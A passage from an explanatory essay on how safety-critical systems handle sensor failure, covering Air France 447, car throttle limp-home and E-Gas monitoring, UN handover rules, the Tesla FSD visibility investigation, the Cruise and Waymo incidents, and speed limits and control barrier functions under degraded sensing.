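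But the crews in the 13 episodes kept control. Nine of the flights had stall warnings, and some crews responded by descending, in one case by 3,500 feet. Most of those crews probably understood alternate law no better than the crew of Air France 447 did, so poor understanding alone doesn't explain the crash.

The closest match is a TAM flight in November 2003. At least two of the A330's probes iced up at 36,000 feet, the autopilot disengaged, and both pilots pulled back, one of them to the stop. The stall warning sounded several times, and each time the crew pushed forward, hard enough to make the load factor swing between 1.96 g and -0.26 g. Even so, the altitude varied by less than 600 feet over the four minutes.

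The TAM flight suggests that startle can account for the pilot's first pull on the sidestick of Air France 447. The BEA calls that reaction fairly easy to understand, because the autopilot disconnected suddenly at night, in turbulence, with ice crystals rattling on the windscreen, and the pilot had been worrying about the weather for half an hour. It finds the persistence of the pull much harder to explain. The pilot may have been focused on the roll, acting on an earlier wish to climb out of the cloud, or faced with too much to process, but the BEA could not choose between these explanations.

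### Training for an absent protection

Both co-pilots had practised flight with unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous six months. In that exercise the three airspeeds went wrong together, so no failure messages appeared, and the crew had to notice that the speed didn't fit the pitch and thrust. On the night of the accident many messages appeared, but none identified the problem. The exercise also took place at low altitude. Air France pilots told the BEA that it involved little or no surprise, because they were expecting to use the procedure.

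Their stall training had similar gaps. Each co-pilot had experienced stall buffet in alternate law during his A320 course, one in 1998 and the other in 2004, but in exercises where he expected the stall. Neither had trained to fly by hand at high altitude. Simulators could not reproduce a fully developed stall because their data came from flight tests that stopped short of one.

According to the BEA, Airbus' training manual called practice in recovering from unusual attitudes superfluous because the protections existed. This reasoning holds only while the protections work. The better a safety layer is, the less practice operators get at handling the situations it prevents, and they then face those situations for the first time when it has failed.

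Two simulator experiments published after the accident tested how surprise affects skills that pilots already have. In *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (Casner, Geven and Williams, 2013), 18 airline pilots faced three emergencies from their regular training, including a stall. They responded appropriately and consistently when the events came in the familiar way, but less appropriately and with wide variation when the same events came unexpectedly. In *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* (Landman and colleagues, 2017), 20 airline pilots practised stall recovery and then faced both an expected stall and a surprising one. They followed the recovery steps significantly less well when surprised.

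Both experiments used small samples. Pilots in a simulator also know that something will probably go wrong, which I would expect to make the measured effect too small, if anything. Neither experiment reproduced a warning that stops during a stall, so they support the startle explanation in general but can't show how much startle mattered on this flight.

### Two pilots with separate pictures

Good cooperation between the pilots might still have saved the aircraft. At about 2:10:27 the pilot in the left seat noticed the climb and told the pilot flying several times to descend. The pilot flying agreed and lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. The left-seat pilot then seems to have assumed that the problem was under control. He went back to dealing with the failure, switched instrument sources and started calling the captain.

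The pilot in the left seat couldn't easily see what the pilot flying was doing with the stick, because Airbus sidesticks are small, sit on opposite sides of the cockpit and don't move together. The pilot flying never said what pitch or altitude he was aiming for. At 2:11:37 the pilot in the left seat took control, and his colleague took it back almost immediately without saying so.

The captain had also left it unclear which co-pilot was in charge. He implicitly chose the less experienced one as his relief before the other had arrived in the cockpit. After the autopilot disconnected, the more experienced man took the lead, though neither of them said so.

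Noise made it harder for the crew to understand their situation. In the 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnecting and the continuous stall warning, an alert for leaving the selected altitude sounded for 34 seconds. The button that silences this alert was unlit, and one of the pilots pressed the lit button next to it, which cancels a different alert. The BEA can't rule out that the crew never consciously identified the stall warning.

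### Who was responsible?

The BEA doesn't assign blame. Its summary of the causes mainly lists what the crew did or failed to do, but in its analysis the BEA traces many of these actions and omissions to training, displays and procedures that other crews shared.

Before the accident, Airbus relied on pilots as the fallback when probes failed. Between February 2005 and March 2009, ten airlines reported 16 cases on A330s and A340s in which ice or water had probably blocked at least two probes. Six of these involved stall warnings. Airbus concluded each time that the systems had worked as designed. It rated the failure as "major", below the two most serious categories, because it assumed pilots were trained in the procedure for handling it. EASA agreed in March 2009 that it didn't need to make new probes mandatory. The assumption about training looks weak in hindsight, given how rarely crews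 used the procedure. At the criminal trial in 2022, Airbus blamed pilot error.

Pilots' representatives gave more weight to the aircraft's role in the accident. SNPL, the main French airline pilots' union, suspended its participation in the investigation in August 2011 after learning that the BEA had removed a recommendation about the stall warning from its interim report. The BEA said the recommendation was premature, and its final report includes one on the stall warning.

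The French courts have also disagreed. A lower court acquitted Air France and Airbus in April 2023. According to Claims Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty in 2009 Rio-Paris Crash* (2026), it found errors of "imprudence" but no indisputable causal link to the accident. On 21 May 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal convicted both companies of involuntary manslaughter. AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026) reports that the court held them "solely and entirely responsible" and fined each the maximum €225,000. Airbus said it would take the case to France's highest court, according to France 24's *French court finds Air France, Airbus guilty of involuntary manslaughter* (2026).

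"Solely and entirely" makes more sense as a statement about who should have foreseen the situation and prepared the crew for it than as a statement about causes. The causal reading is hard to reconcile with the BEA's account, because the pilot's inputs plainly took the aircraft out of its flight envelope.

### What the BEA recommended

The BEA issued 41 safety recommendations, several of them about the displays and warnings. It asked EASA to review how the stall warning works when measured speeds are very low, and to determine when a visual stall indication should be mandatory alongside the audible warning. It also called for a review of whether the flight director should reappear without crew action, and of how to change its logic so that it either disappears or gives suitable orders during a stall warning. It also recommended studying a dedicated message for cases like this one, in which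 the computers had detected a pattern typical of iced probes but showed the crew only the consequences.

The BEA also asked EASA and the FAA to evaluate whether airliners should have an angle-of-attack indicator that pilots can read directly. On Air France 447 the three vanes gave usable readings throughout the climb, so an indicator would have shown the angle rising while the crew still had time to lower the nose. But they would have had to notice it among everything else on the panel, and if it had used the same 60-knot rule as the stall warning, it would have gone blank when the warning stopped.

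Regulators acted fastest on the equipment. In August 2009 EASA ordered airlines to replace the type of probe fitted to the aircraft, and in December 2010 it required a flight-manual procedure to stop A330 and A340 crews from relying on an autopilot or flight director that becomes available again while the airspeeds are still wrong. Training took longer to change. US rules adopted in 2013, partly in response to a 2009 stall accident near Buffalo, gave airlines until 2019 to have pilots practise full stalls in simulators. From 2016, European airlines had to add training in preventing and recovering from upsets. Neither EASA nor the FAA followed up the angle-of-attack recommendation with a general requirement for airliners.

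## What do cars do when their sensors fail?

A car can usually slow down or stop after a sensor failure, whereas an airliner has to keep flying. Slowing down or stopping is nearly always a good response for an engine controller. Automated driving is harder, because the car needs working sensors to stop in a sensible place, and the person who might take over may not be watching the road.

### Limp-home

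Most modern cars connect the accelerator pedal to the engine electronically rather than by cable. Sensors measure the pedal's position, a computer works out how much torque the driver wants, and an electric motor moves the throttle (the valve that lets air into a petrol engine). A false pedal reading could therefore make the car surge forward.

To guard against this, the pedal has two sensors with separate circuits and different voltage ranges. In one common design, the first goes from 1 to 4 volts as the driver presses the pedal and the second from 0.5 to 2 volts, so the first should always read twice as high. If the two signal wires touch, both show the same voltage, and the computer can detect the fault. Two identical sensors would still agree after such a short, so comparing them would not reveal this common-cause failure.

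If one pedal sensor fails on a Toyota with an electronic throttle, the computer uses the other and reduces engine power. If both fail, it treats the pedal as released and the engine idles. After a fault in the throttle motor, the computer cuts the motor's current and a spring returns the valve to a slightly open position. Engineers call this kind of degraded mode limp-home because it leaves enough power to reach a garage. Even if the readings recover, the car normally stays in limp-home until the driver switches off the ignition.

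With only one sensor left, the computer has nothing to compare it with, so the next error could pass unnoticed. Cutting the available power limits how much harm that error can do.

The computer can also malfunction while the sensors are working correctly. German carmakers agreed on a standard design for this problem, the E-Gas monitoring concept, which has three levels. The first calculates the torque and drives the throttle. The second independently calculates how much torque the pedal position permits and compares that limit with an estimate of the torque the engine is producing. The third is a separate chip that keeps sending test questions to the main processor and cuts power to the throttle motor if the answers are wrong or late. In *EGAS Architecture Concept*, an engineer who blogs as nvdungx has applied the design outside combustion engines and expects its core principles to hold for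 any kind of project.

### What NASA found in Toyota's throttles

After drivers reported Toyotas accelerating on their own, NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, brought in NASA engineers to examine the throttles. NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* describes how the engineers went through the throttle and pedal controls one function at a time and considered how each could go wrong. According to the US Department of Transportation, NASA found no evidence that an electronic malfunction had caused large unintended accelerations. NHTSA and NASA found no mechanical causes beyond the known ones, sticking pedals and pedals that became trapped.

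NASA found that two electrical faults, each within a narrow range of resistance, could in theory get past the pedal check by together imitating a valid signal from a pressed pedal. But single faults should be far more common than such pairs and would leave fault codes, and the repair records did not show as many codes as one would expect. This is a decent argument against this explanation, but it can't rule out a rare event, and NASA accepted that a lack of proof did not make an electronic cause impossible.

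The software was still in dispute in 2013, when the software expert Michael Barr testified for the plaintiffs in an Oklahoma trial over a fatal Camry crash. He said that a single program task handled both the throttle command and many of the fail-safes, so if that task stopped running, the throttle could stay open without much of its protection. The jury found Toyota liable, and the company settled. Whether or not this caused the crash, a monitor that stops together with the controller it checks is a bad design.

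After the NASA study, NHTSA considered a rule requiring brake override, which cuts engine power when the driver presses the brake. This lets the driver overcome a runaway throttle without anyone first having to find out whether a sensor, the software or a floor mat caused it.

### How long a fault can last

ISO 26262, the road-vehicle safety standard, defines terms for what a car must do after a fault and how quickly. A safe state is an operating mode without unreasonable risk. The fault-tolerant time interval is the shortest time from the start of a fault to a possible hazardous event if no safety mechanism acts. The car must both detect the fault and react to it within this interval, as with the timers in aircraft monitors.

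For a throttle, the interval might be about half a second. If the monitor needs 0.3 seconds to confirm that the engine is producing too much torque, the electronics have less than 0.2 seconds to close the throttle. They can do this easily, because they only have to cut an electric current and a spring then closes the throttle.

Some systems can't reach a safe state that fast. For these, the standard defines emergency operation, a mode that keeps the vehicle safe between the first reaction to the fault and the safe state. Emergency operation has its own time limit, because the car is relying on its remaining components and a second fault could be worse. A car that loses one of its two steering motors can use the other to pull over, but it shouldn't keep driving on one motor for days.

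The throttle is an easy case for a few reasons. Closing it requires no knowledge of the surroundings. The driver is already steering, watching the road and able to brake, so losing engine power doesn't leave any of those jobs undone. And the safe state is close to ordinary driving, since drivers lift their foot off the pedal all the time. (It isn't entirely free of risk: a car that loses power while overtaking or crossing a railway line is in trouble.)

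An automated car that loses its forward camera has none of these advantages. Braking hard in its lane may cause a rear-end crash, and moving to the shoulder requires the car to detect the lane markings, the shoulder and anyone already on it. An emergency stop can therefore take many seconds and depends on sensor readings that the fault may have removed.

### Handing over to the driver

Whether a driver can help depends on the level of automation. In a Level 2 system, the driver supervises continuously and must intervene without being asked. In a Level 3 system, the driver may look away but must take over on request. A Level 4 vehicle has no human fallback, as Zheng and colleagues note, so it must reach a minimal risk condition by itself, which is a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when the trip can't continue.

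UN Regulation 157 sets the timing for handing control back to the driver in Level 3 lane-keeping on motorways. It originally covered speeds up to 60 km/h and has covered speeds up to 130 km/h since January 2023. When the system can't continue, it issues a transition demand, a request for the driver to take over, and must escalate the warning within four seconds. Meanwhile, it keeps driving and may slow down. If the driver doesn't respond, it begins a minimum risk manoeuvre, usually at least ten seconds after the demand began. It switches on the hazard lights and brakes to a stop, normally at no more than 4 m/s².

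At 130 km/h, or about 36 m/s, a car travels 361 metres in ten seconds. Braking at 4 m/s² takes another 9 seconds and 163 metres. So a system at full speed with an unresponsive driver may have to keep driving safely for 19 seconds and more than half a kilometre after it detects that it can't continue. A system with one forward camera and no backup could not meet this fail-operational requirement.

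As an exception, the regulation lets the car start the manoeuvre immediately after a severe failure. This seems right, because ten more seconds of driving are useful only if the system can still drive. The regulation also distinguishes planned events, such as a motorway exit, from unplanned ones, such as a sudden sensor failure. For a planned event, the demand must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it, even if the driver never responds.

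If a minimum risk manoeuvre ends in a standstill, the driver must restart the vehicle before reactivating the system, so this change latches, as limp-home mode does.

Ten seconds is long enough for most drivers to look up and put their hands on the wheel, but a driver who has been reading may need longer to understand the traffic. Experiments on takeover displays show that the form of the request also matters. The manoeuvre at the end covers drivers who do nothing, but it gives less protection if a driver grabs the wheel after three seconds without understanding what is wrong.

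A newer, broader draft UN regulation on automated driving relies less on fixed numbers and more on a safety case, in which the manufacturer argues with evidence that its vehicle handles failures acceptably. This suits robotaxis, since no single handover time fits a car without a driver, but how well it works depends on how closely regulators examine the evidence. UN Regulation 171, also newer, covers driver assistance, where the driver remains responsible throughout. Popa (2026) reports in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* that the Dutch regulator approved Tesla's FSD Supervised under Regulation 171 in April 2026 and sealed its own safety review at Tesla's request.

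### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a Level 2 system, so the driver has to supervise it. It steers, brakes and accelerates using cameras alone. Tesla began removing radar from this task in mid-2021. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla added software at the same time to detect when the cameras' view had degraded.

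NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 after four crash reports. It is investigating whether the detection software fails to recognise degraded visibility and warn the driver appropriately. All cameras perform badly in some conditions, so the camera's weakness alone would not be the defect if the driver got a useful warning in time.

The investigation now covers nine crashes, one fatal and one with an injury. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until just before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar surroundings. In each, FSD either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

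| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| Mid-2021 | Tesla starts moving to cameras only and adds degradation detection |
| 28 November 2023 | Fatal crash |
| 27 June 2024 | Tesla submits its report of that crash under NHTSA's reporting order |
| 28 June 2024 | Tesla begins developing an update to the detection software |
| 17 October 2024 | NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation covering about 2.4 million vehicles |
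| 18 March 2026 | NHTSA upgrades it to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million |
| 2 July 2026 | NHTSA sends Tesla 24 detailed requests |
| 6 August 2026 | NHTSA gives Tesla until 23 September for eight of the answers |

Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. NHTSA is concerned about the detection system both before and after the update. As of March, it didn't know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it. It is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

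Tesla described a separate approach to glare in an April 2025 earnings call, a "direct photon-counting" capability that it said eliminates the degradation glare causes. If this works, it would remove one of the conditions, which is better than warning about it. But fog and dust block light before it reaches the camera, and more sensitive processing of the remaining light can't fully restore the lost information.

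Nine crashes is a small number for a fleet of this size, and it doesn't show that FSD crashes more often in poor visibility than human drivers do. The July letter asks Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would help with that comparison. NHTSA thinks the count could also be too low, because Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes uniformly.

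### The intervals that NHTSA wants

The most useful part of NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) is a request for the system's timing. For each kind and severity of reduced visibility that leads FSD to disengage, Tesla has to give the time between

- the obscurity first coming into view and the system recognising it,
- recognition and the decision to stay engaged or disengage,
- initial detection and any alert to the driver,
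- the alert and disengagement.

Tesla must also describe any braking, slowing or steering at or before disengagement, and list the conditions that the system can't recognise at all.

These intervals determine whether the driver is a realistic fallback. Roughly, the following has to hold:

$$t_{\text{recognise}} + t_{\text{alert}} + t_{\text{driver}} < t_{\text{hazard}}$$

Here $t_{\text{recognise}}$ runs from the moment the obscurity comes into view, $t_{\text{alert}}$ is the further delay before the warning, and $t_{\text{driver}}$ is the time the driver needs to understand the warning and act. In an invented example, a dust cloud becomes visible 150 metres ahead of a car travelling at 30 m/s, so the car enters it after 5 seconds. If recognition takes 3 seconds and the alert comes a second later, the driver has 1 second left before the car enters the dust. Eliminating the alert delay would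 give the driver 1 more second, but faster recognition could add up to 3.

When the system never recognises a condition, the left side of the inequality has no limit, and a better alert does not help. The driver then has to notice the problem without a prompt.

A supervising driver still needs the car to warn them when its cameras are impaired, because the driver can see fog through the windscreen but can't see what the camera sees. Low sun that a visor blocks for the driver may still blind a camera, and a car that has driven through light fog for ten minutes without trouble gives no outward sign that it has just stopped detecting the vehicle in front. A footnote on Tesla's website states that FSD requires active supervision and does "not make the vehicle autonomous", so Tesla could reply that noticing such conditions is the driver's job. However, NHTSA writes that drivers in the nine crashes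 may have been unaware that FSD's ability to detect hazards was inhibited, or that they were responsible for intervening.

The letter also lists 15 public claims about the system and asks Tesla whether each is accurate. In one, Elon Musk replied to a post about FSD struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight by writing "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions". In another, Tesla wrote that FSD Supervised "can drive in whiteout conditions". A driver who believes these posts has less reason to take over when visibility worsens, which weakens the fallback Tesla relies on.

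In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked for the reasons and for any tests of how the change affected drivers' ability to respond. A quieter alert could be justified if the old one sounded so often that drivers ignored it, but Tesla would need data on false alarms and missed warnings to show this. NHTSA also asks what Tesla did to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes caused more missed detections. A threshold that prevents unnecessary braking in harmless haze may also delay the car's response in dangerous fog.

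One request concerns an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA considers particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of camera-only sensing. The title alone is weak evidence of what Tesla's engineers concluded. Radar would help because fog affects it much less than it affects cameras. The software could also compare radar with the cameras, and a vehicle that appeared on radar but not on camera could indicate that the cameras' view had degraded.

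NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) lists the eight answers for which Tesla got six more weeks, including the data on individual crashes, the driver alerts and the "Radar Saves Us" material. The answer about the intervals was not among them and was still due on 12 August. Tesla's answers aren't public, and no recall or closure of the case has been announced. According to Electrek (2026), an engineering analysis is the last investigative step before a recall or closure.

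### Cruise, October 2023

A driverless car needs a safe way to end its trip, but this manoeuvre badly injured a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit her and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi had barely begun to brake when it hit her at about 19 mph. It stopped, then tried to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

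Cruise's lawyers hired the engineering firm Exponent to reconstruct the crash. Exponent found that the software had detected the collision but misclassified it as a side impact. Cruise had programmed the car to pull out of traffic after a minor side impact, which is reasonable. The woman's legs were visible to one of the side cameras throughout, but the software did not correctly classify or track them. The perception system did not end the manoeuvre. The car stopped for good after a much cruder check on its wheels detected abnormal motion and registered a vehicle fault.

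California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because, it said, the company had withheld footage of the dragging. In November Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles and changed it so that a car would remain stationary after this kind of collision. Cruise estimated that with the old software, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 to 100 million miles, a distance a large fleet could drive in a year. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024.

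The original design had one rule for where to stop and relied on an accurate classification to apply it. When the classification is uncertain, a car that stays still after a trivial bump blocks a lane for a while, but a car that moves with someone underneath may kill them. The second error is so much worse on a city street that the car should move only with good evidence that nobody is under or beside it. The software did something closer to the opposite, pulling over unless it recognised a reason to stay.

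### Waymo, December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation contributed to a power cut that affected about 130,000 customers in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark, and some of Waymo's robotaxis stopped at or near intersections and stayed there, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

The cars' sensors were working. Waymo had programmed them to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and according to the company they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But sometimes a car sends a remote worker a request to confirm that its plan is sensible. The power cut produced a spike in these requests, and cars waited for answers.

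Waits for remote help grow quickly when requests arrive faster than workers can handle them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten remote workers each take 30 seconds per request, so together they can handle 20 a minute. On a normal day, 5 requests arrive a minute and nobody waits long. If 40 a minute arrive during a blackout, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting, and a new request takes ten minutes to reach the front. Each stationary car also blocks others, which may then need help too.

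This is a common-cause failure of the fallback. A remote team sized for independent problems can't cope when one event gives every car the same problem at once. Asking for confirmation is cautious for one car, but when a whole fleet does it, the cars can obstruct fire engines and buses. Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution during its early deployment. It announced an update that would give the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively, and promised to improve its emergency procedures.

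The update lowers the risk from stopped cars but brings back some of the risk from driving on. This is probably a good trade if the cars reliably recognise cross traffic at dark intersections, as 7,000 crossings suggest. But 7,000 crossings are too few to establish a very low crash rate, and the cars would still need to ask for help at the strangest intersections. When the queue for help is long, Waymo could also have the cars pull over before an intersection, which would at least keep the intersection clear.

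### Stopping on a motorway

Stopping in a live lane is much more dangerous where traffic moves fast. Popa describes two crashes in October 2025 that each killed the driver of a Tesla Model 3 standing still in a freeway lane with driver assistance engaged. In Florida, a lorry knocked the car into a second lorry at about 9.25 pm. In Arizona, a pickup truck hit the car from behind just after 3 am.

Tesla redacted its accounts of both crashes, so the cause of the stops isn't known. A sensor fault or a false detection may have caused them. Tesla's driver assistance can also stop the car when a driver doesn't respond to warnings. If that happened here, the fallback worked as designed but stopped the cars in a very dangerous place. Whatever the cause, a stationary car isn't necessarily in a minimal risk condition, even if the software classes it as one.

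Slowing down gives following drivers more time to react than stopping does. A driver who is travelling at 65 mph, or 29 m/s, and notices the car from 100 metres away at night will reach it in about 3.4 seconds if it is stationary. If the car is still moving at 40 mph, the gap closes at only 11 m/s and the driver has about 9 seconds. The slower car can also keep moving towards an exit or a shoulder, as long as it has enough sensing left to stay in its lane.

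### When to stop, slow down or hand over

The safer response depends mostly on what the car can still sense, who is able to take over and what is behind it.

| Situation | Safer response | What could go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One pedal sensor lost, driver in control | Reduce power | Too little power to merge or overtake |
| One camera blocked in clear weather, driver available | Hand over while the remaining sensors keep the car in its lane | Driver takes over without understanding the traffic |
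| Fog or dust ahead, driver supervising | Slow down and alert at the same time | Traffic behind closes in |
| Partial sensor loss on a motorway, no driver | Slow down and continue to a shoulder or exit | A second fault on the way |
| Almost all sensing lost | Brake to a stop along the last known clear path, with hazard lights | A crash from behind |
| Contact with something the car can't identify, on a city street | Stay still | A blocked lane |

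Handing control to the driver works best when the fault is in the car and the driver can see clearly. It works less well in fog, which affects the driver's eyes as well as the cameras. The driver may still do better than the car by judging what the fog could hide, but nobody can see far enough to drive safely at 70 mph, so the car should slow down before or during the handover.

Slowing down is a good first response to most partial failures, since it gives the sensors, the software and the driver more time and makes any crash less severe. How much to slow down depends on how far the car can still see. Slowing down can be the wrong response when the car is much slower than the traffic around it, or when the reading that triggered it is false, as when a car brakes for a shadow under a bridge.

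A full stop makes sense when the car would otherwise be driving almost blind, or when moving could hurt someone beside it. But designers should prepare for it before the sensors fail. Zheng and colleagues distinguish reactive methods, which switch to a fallback after detecting a problem, from proactive ones, which keep a workable path open for each plausible outcome. They find that designers mostly handle internal faults reactively. For a motorway car, it seems better to borrow from the proactive approach and always keep an up-to-date path to the shoulder in memory. If the cameras then fail, the car can follow a path it calculated a fraction of a second earlier, using wheel-speed and inertial sensors, which work without a view of the road. The path goes out of date within seconds as other vehicles move, so the car has to start slowing down immediately.

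## How should limits change as sensing gets worse?

A car's top speed should depend on how far ahead its sensors can reliably detect an obstacle. Call this distance the trusted range, $D$. If the car needs time $\tau$ to react and then brakes at deceleration $a$, it can stop within $D$ only if its speed is at most

$$v_{\max} = -a\tau + \sqrt{(a\tau)^2 + 2aD}$$

This is the warehouse robot's stopping formula, solved for speed and without the extra margin. With 1 second of reaction and braking at 6 m/s², it gives:

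| Trusted range | Top speed | Distance while reacting | Distance while braking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 m | 21.5 m/s (77 km/h) | 21.5 m | 38.5 m |
| 40 m | 16.7 m/s (60 km/h) | 16.7 m | 23.3 m |
| 20 m | 10.6 m/s (38 km/h) | 10.6 m | 9.4 m |

If the range shrinks slowly, the car can slow down with it. When the range shrinks from 60 to 20 metres, the speed limit falls by 10.9 m/s, and the car needs about 5.4 seconds of gentle braking at 2 m/s² to slow by that much.

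A sudden drop in sensing range is much worse. A car doing 21.5 m/s when its range falls from 60 to 20 metres will travel more than 20 metres before the brakes come on. Even if they came on instantly, it would hit an obstacle 20 metres ahead at about 15 m/s. Swerving is no safer, because the car can't sense whether the next lane is free. So no command is safe any more, although neither the car nor the road has changed.

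Like the car that Hobbs and colleagues place two feet from a wall, this car hasn't hit anything but is now outside the safe set, the states from which it can be sure of avoiding a crash. Here the safe set shrank because the car's sensing got worse. Zheng and colleagues describe a similar effect when a car's view is blocked. The car handles as before, but fewer positions and speeds are safe because someone may be hidden behind the obstruction.

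The limit therefore has to allow for degradation before it happens. A car with 60 metres of range should drive at 16.7 m/s to stay safe if it could suddenly lose 20 metres of that range. If its range could drop to 20 metres, it should drive at 10.6 m/s, as if the fog were already there. Because this slows the car so much, designers need a good estimate of how much range it can lose at once.

The answer depends mostly on what remains after one failure. Suppose a camera and a radar together give 60 metres, and the radar alone gives 40. A camera failure then costs 20 metres, and the right limit is 16.7 m/s even while both work. With no radar, a camera failure leaves nothing, and no speed above zero passes this test. (It is a strict test, since it ignores what the car saw a moment earlier.)

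The speed limit also depends on how long the safety layer takes to detect the loss of range. If detection takes half a second, the effective reaction time is 1.5 seconds, and the limit at 60 metres falls from 21.5 to 19.3 m/s.

### Handing over while the backup still works

The hard part of runtime assurance is deciding when the checked backup should take over from the main controller. Under the rule in *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), the backup must take over immediately unless the system would stay safe if the main controller ran for one more control interval and the backup took over after that.

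A common shortcut avoids simulating this every time. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) takes the set of recoverable states, from which the backup can keep the system safe indefinitely, and shrinks it by a margin based on the fastest the state can change and the length of one interval. The system switches to the backup as soon as it leaves the smaller set.

A car at 21.5 m/s moves about 2 metres in a 0.1-second interval, but a failing sensor can remove 40 metres of trusted range in that time. A margin that covers only the car's movement is therefore far too small, and the switch comes too late.

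The arrangement also fails if the backup or the switching logic stops working. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* points out that both must run correctly in every control cycle, while the original Simplex design protected only against faults in the main controller. So the safety layer has to keep checking the backup's sensors too, even when the main controller is working properly.

### Barrier functions

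Switching to a backup is abrupt. A control barrier function allows smaller corrections. It is a number $h(x)$ that is positive when the system's state $x$ is safe and zero at the edge of the safe set. For a car approaching a stopped lorry $d$ metres ahead, a natural choice is the spare stopping distance:

$$h = d - v\tau - \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

The safety filter then accepts only commands $u$ that satisfy

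$$L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)\,u \ge -\alpha(h(x))$$

The first term, $L_f h$, is the rate at which $h$ changes without any command. For the car it is $-v$, because the distance to the lorry shrinks at speed $v$. The second term is what the command adds, and braking makes it positive. On the right, $\alpha(h)$ limits how fast the margin may shrink. This limit falls to zero as the margin does, so the car can use up spare distance while it has plenty but not once it has none. If $h$ starts at or above zero and every command satisfies the constraint, $h$ never falls below zero.

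Suppose $\alpha(h) = 0.5h$, with time in seconds, and a car is travelling at 16.7 m/s. When the lorry is 80 metres away, $h$ is 40 metres and the car may still accelerate at up to 0.9 m/s². At 60 metres it must brake at 1.8 m/s² or more, and at 40 metres, where $h$ is zero, at 4.4 m/s². The filter does not override the driver or driving software until one of these limits applies.

All of this requires the true state. The car has only an estimate $\hat{x}$, and Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, add a term to allow for the error:

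$$L_f h(\hat{x}) + L_g h(\hat{x})\,u - \epsilon(y)\left(K_1 + K_2\|u\|\right) \ge -\alpha(h(\hat{x}))$$

Here $\epsilon(y)$ is the largest possible error in the estimate, given the current measurement $y$, so it can be bigger in fog than in clear weather. $K_1$ bounds how much $L_f h$ and $\alpha(h)$ together can change per unit of error. $K_2$ does the same for $L_g h$, the effect of the command. The size of the command, $\|u\|$, appears because an error about what the brakes or steering will do matters more when the car uses them hard. When $\epsilon = 0$, the formula reduces to the standard one.

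If only the distance to the lorry is uncertain, the new term has the same effect as subtracting $\epsilon$ from the measured distance. With an error of up to 10 metres, the car travelling at 16.7 m/s, a measured 60 metres from the lorry, has to brake at 3.1 m/s² instead of 1.8 m/s². So as sensing gets worse, the filter intervenes earlier and brakes harder.

Dean and colleagues tried this on a simulated Segway, a two-wheeled vehicle that has to balance. With a constant error of 0.2 in the measured pitch angle, the standard filter let the vehicle leave the safe set, but the robust one kept it inside. The results were the same when a model trained on 800 camera images estimated the angle.

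### When the error bound is wrong

If the real error is larger than $\epsilon$, the guarantee no longer holds, and the calculation does not show this. A small excess may do no harm. In the Segway's camera test, the largest error in the robust run was 0.201, just above the assumed 0.2, and the vehicle still stayed safe.

*Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025) gives a more precise result for a related kind of robust barrier. Up to a certain error, the barrier still keeps the system inside the original safe set. Beyond that error, it guarantees only that the system stays inside a larger set. For the car, "stops before the lorry" would become something like "stops no more than 5 metres past the point where it should have stopped", which would still allow a collision if the lorry is within those 5 metres.

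A bound that is too large reduces performance. If the designers assume 20 metres of error and the real error is 2, the car drives at 16.7 m/s on a road where it could safely do about 21. According to *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, making the extra terms very large can also cause the commands to fluctuate drastically in response to tiny changes in the estimate, which reduces the error the system can tolerate. *Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (2025) adapts the terms while the robot is running, which seems better than one fixed setting for all weather. But this method still needs a believable figure for the current error, which has to come from the fault detection described earlier.

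### When no command satisfies the constraint

Suppose the car is travelling at its limit of 21.5 m/s, with the lorry 60 metres ahead, when the error bound jumps from 0 to 20 metres. The constraint now requires braking at 6.9 m/s², but the brakes can deliver only 6. This is the same problem as the sudden drop in range, expressed in different notation.

Dean and colleagues describe the usual remedy, a slack variable. It lets the filter violate the constraint by an amount $\delta$, but at a heavy penalty, so the filter returns a command close to the least bad one. In the example that would be full braking, which is sensible. But the relaxed filter no longer guarantees safety, and its output looks like any other command. Designers should therefore log every $\delta$ above a small tolerance and treat it as a reason to start the fallback.

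Stronger brakes wouldn't always help, because if the estimate is poor enough, the filter can't determine whether a command makes things better or worse. For example, if a robot's sensors detect a pillar ahead but not whether it is slightly to the left or right, the filter can't determine which way to steer. Dean and colleagues derive the largest tolerable error. Roughly, the error must be small enough that the command certainly helps, unless the system is safe without any command.

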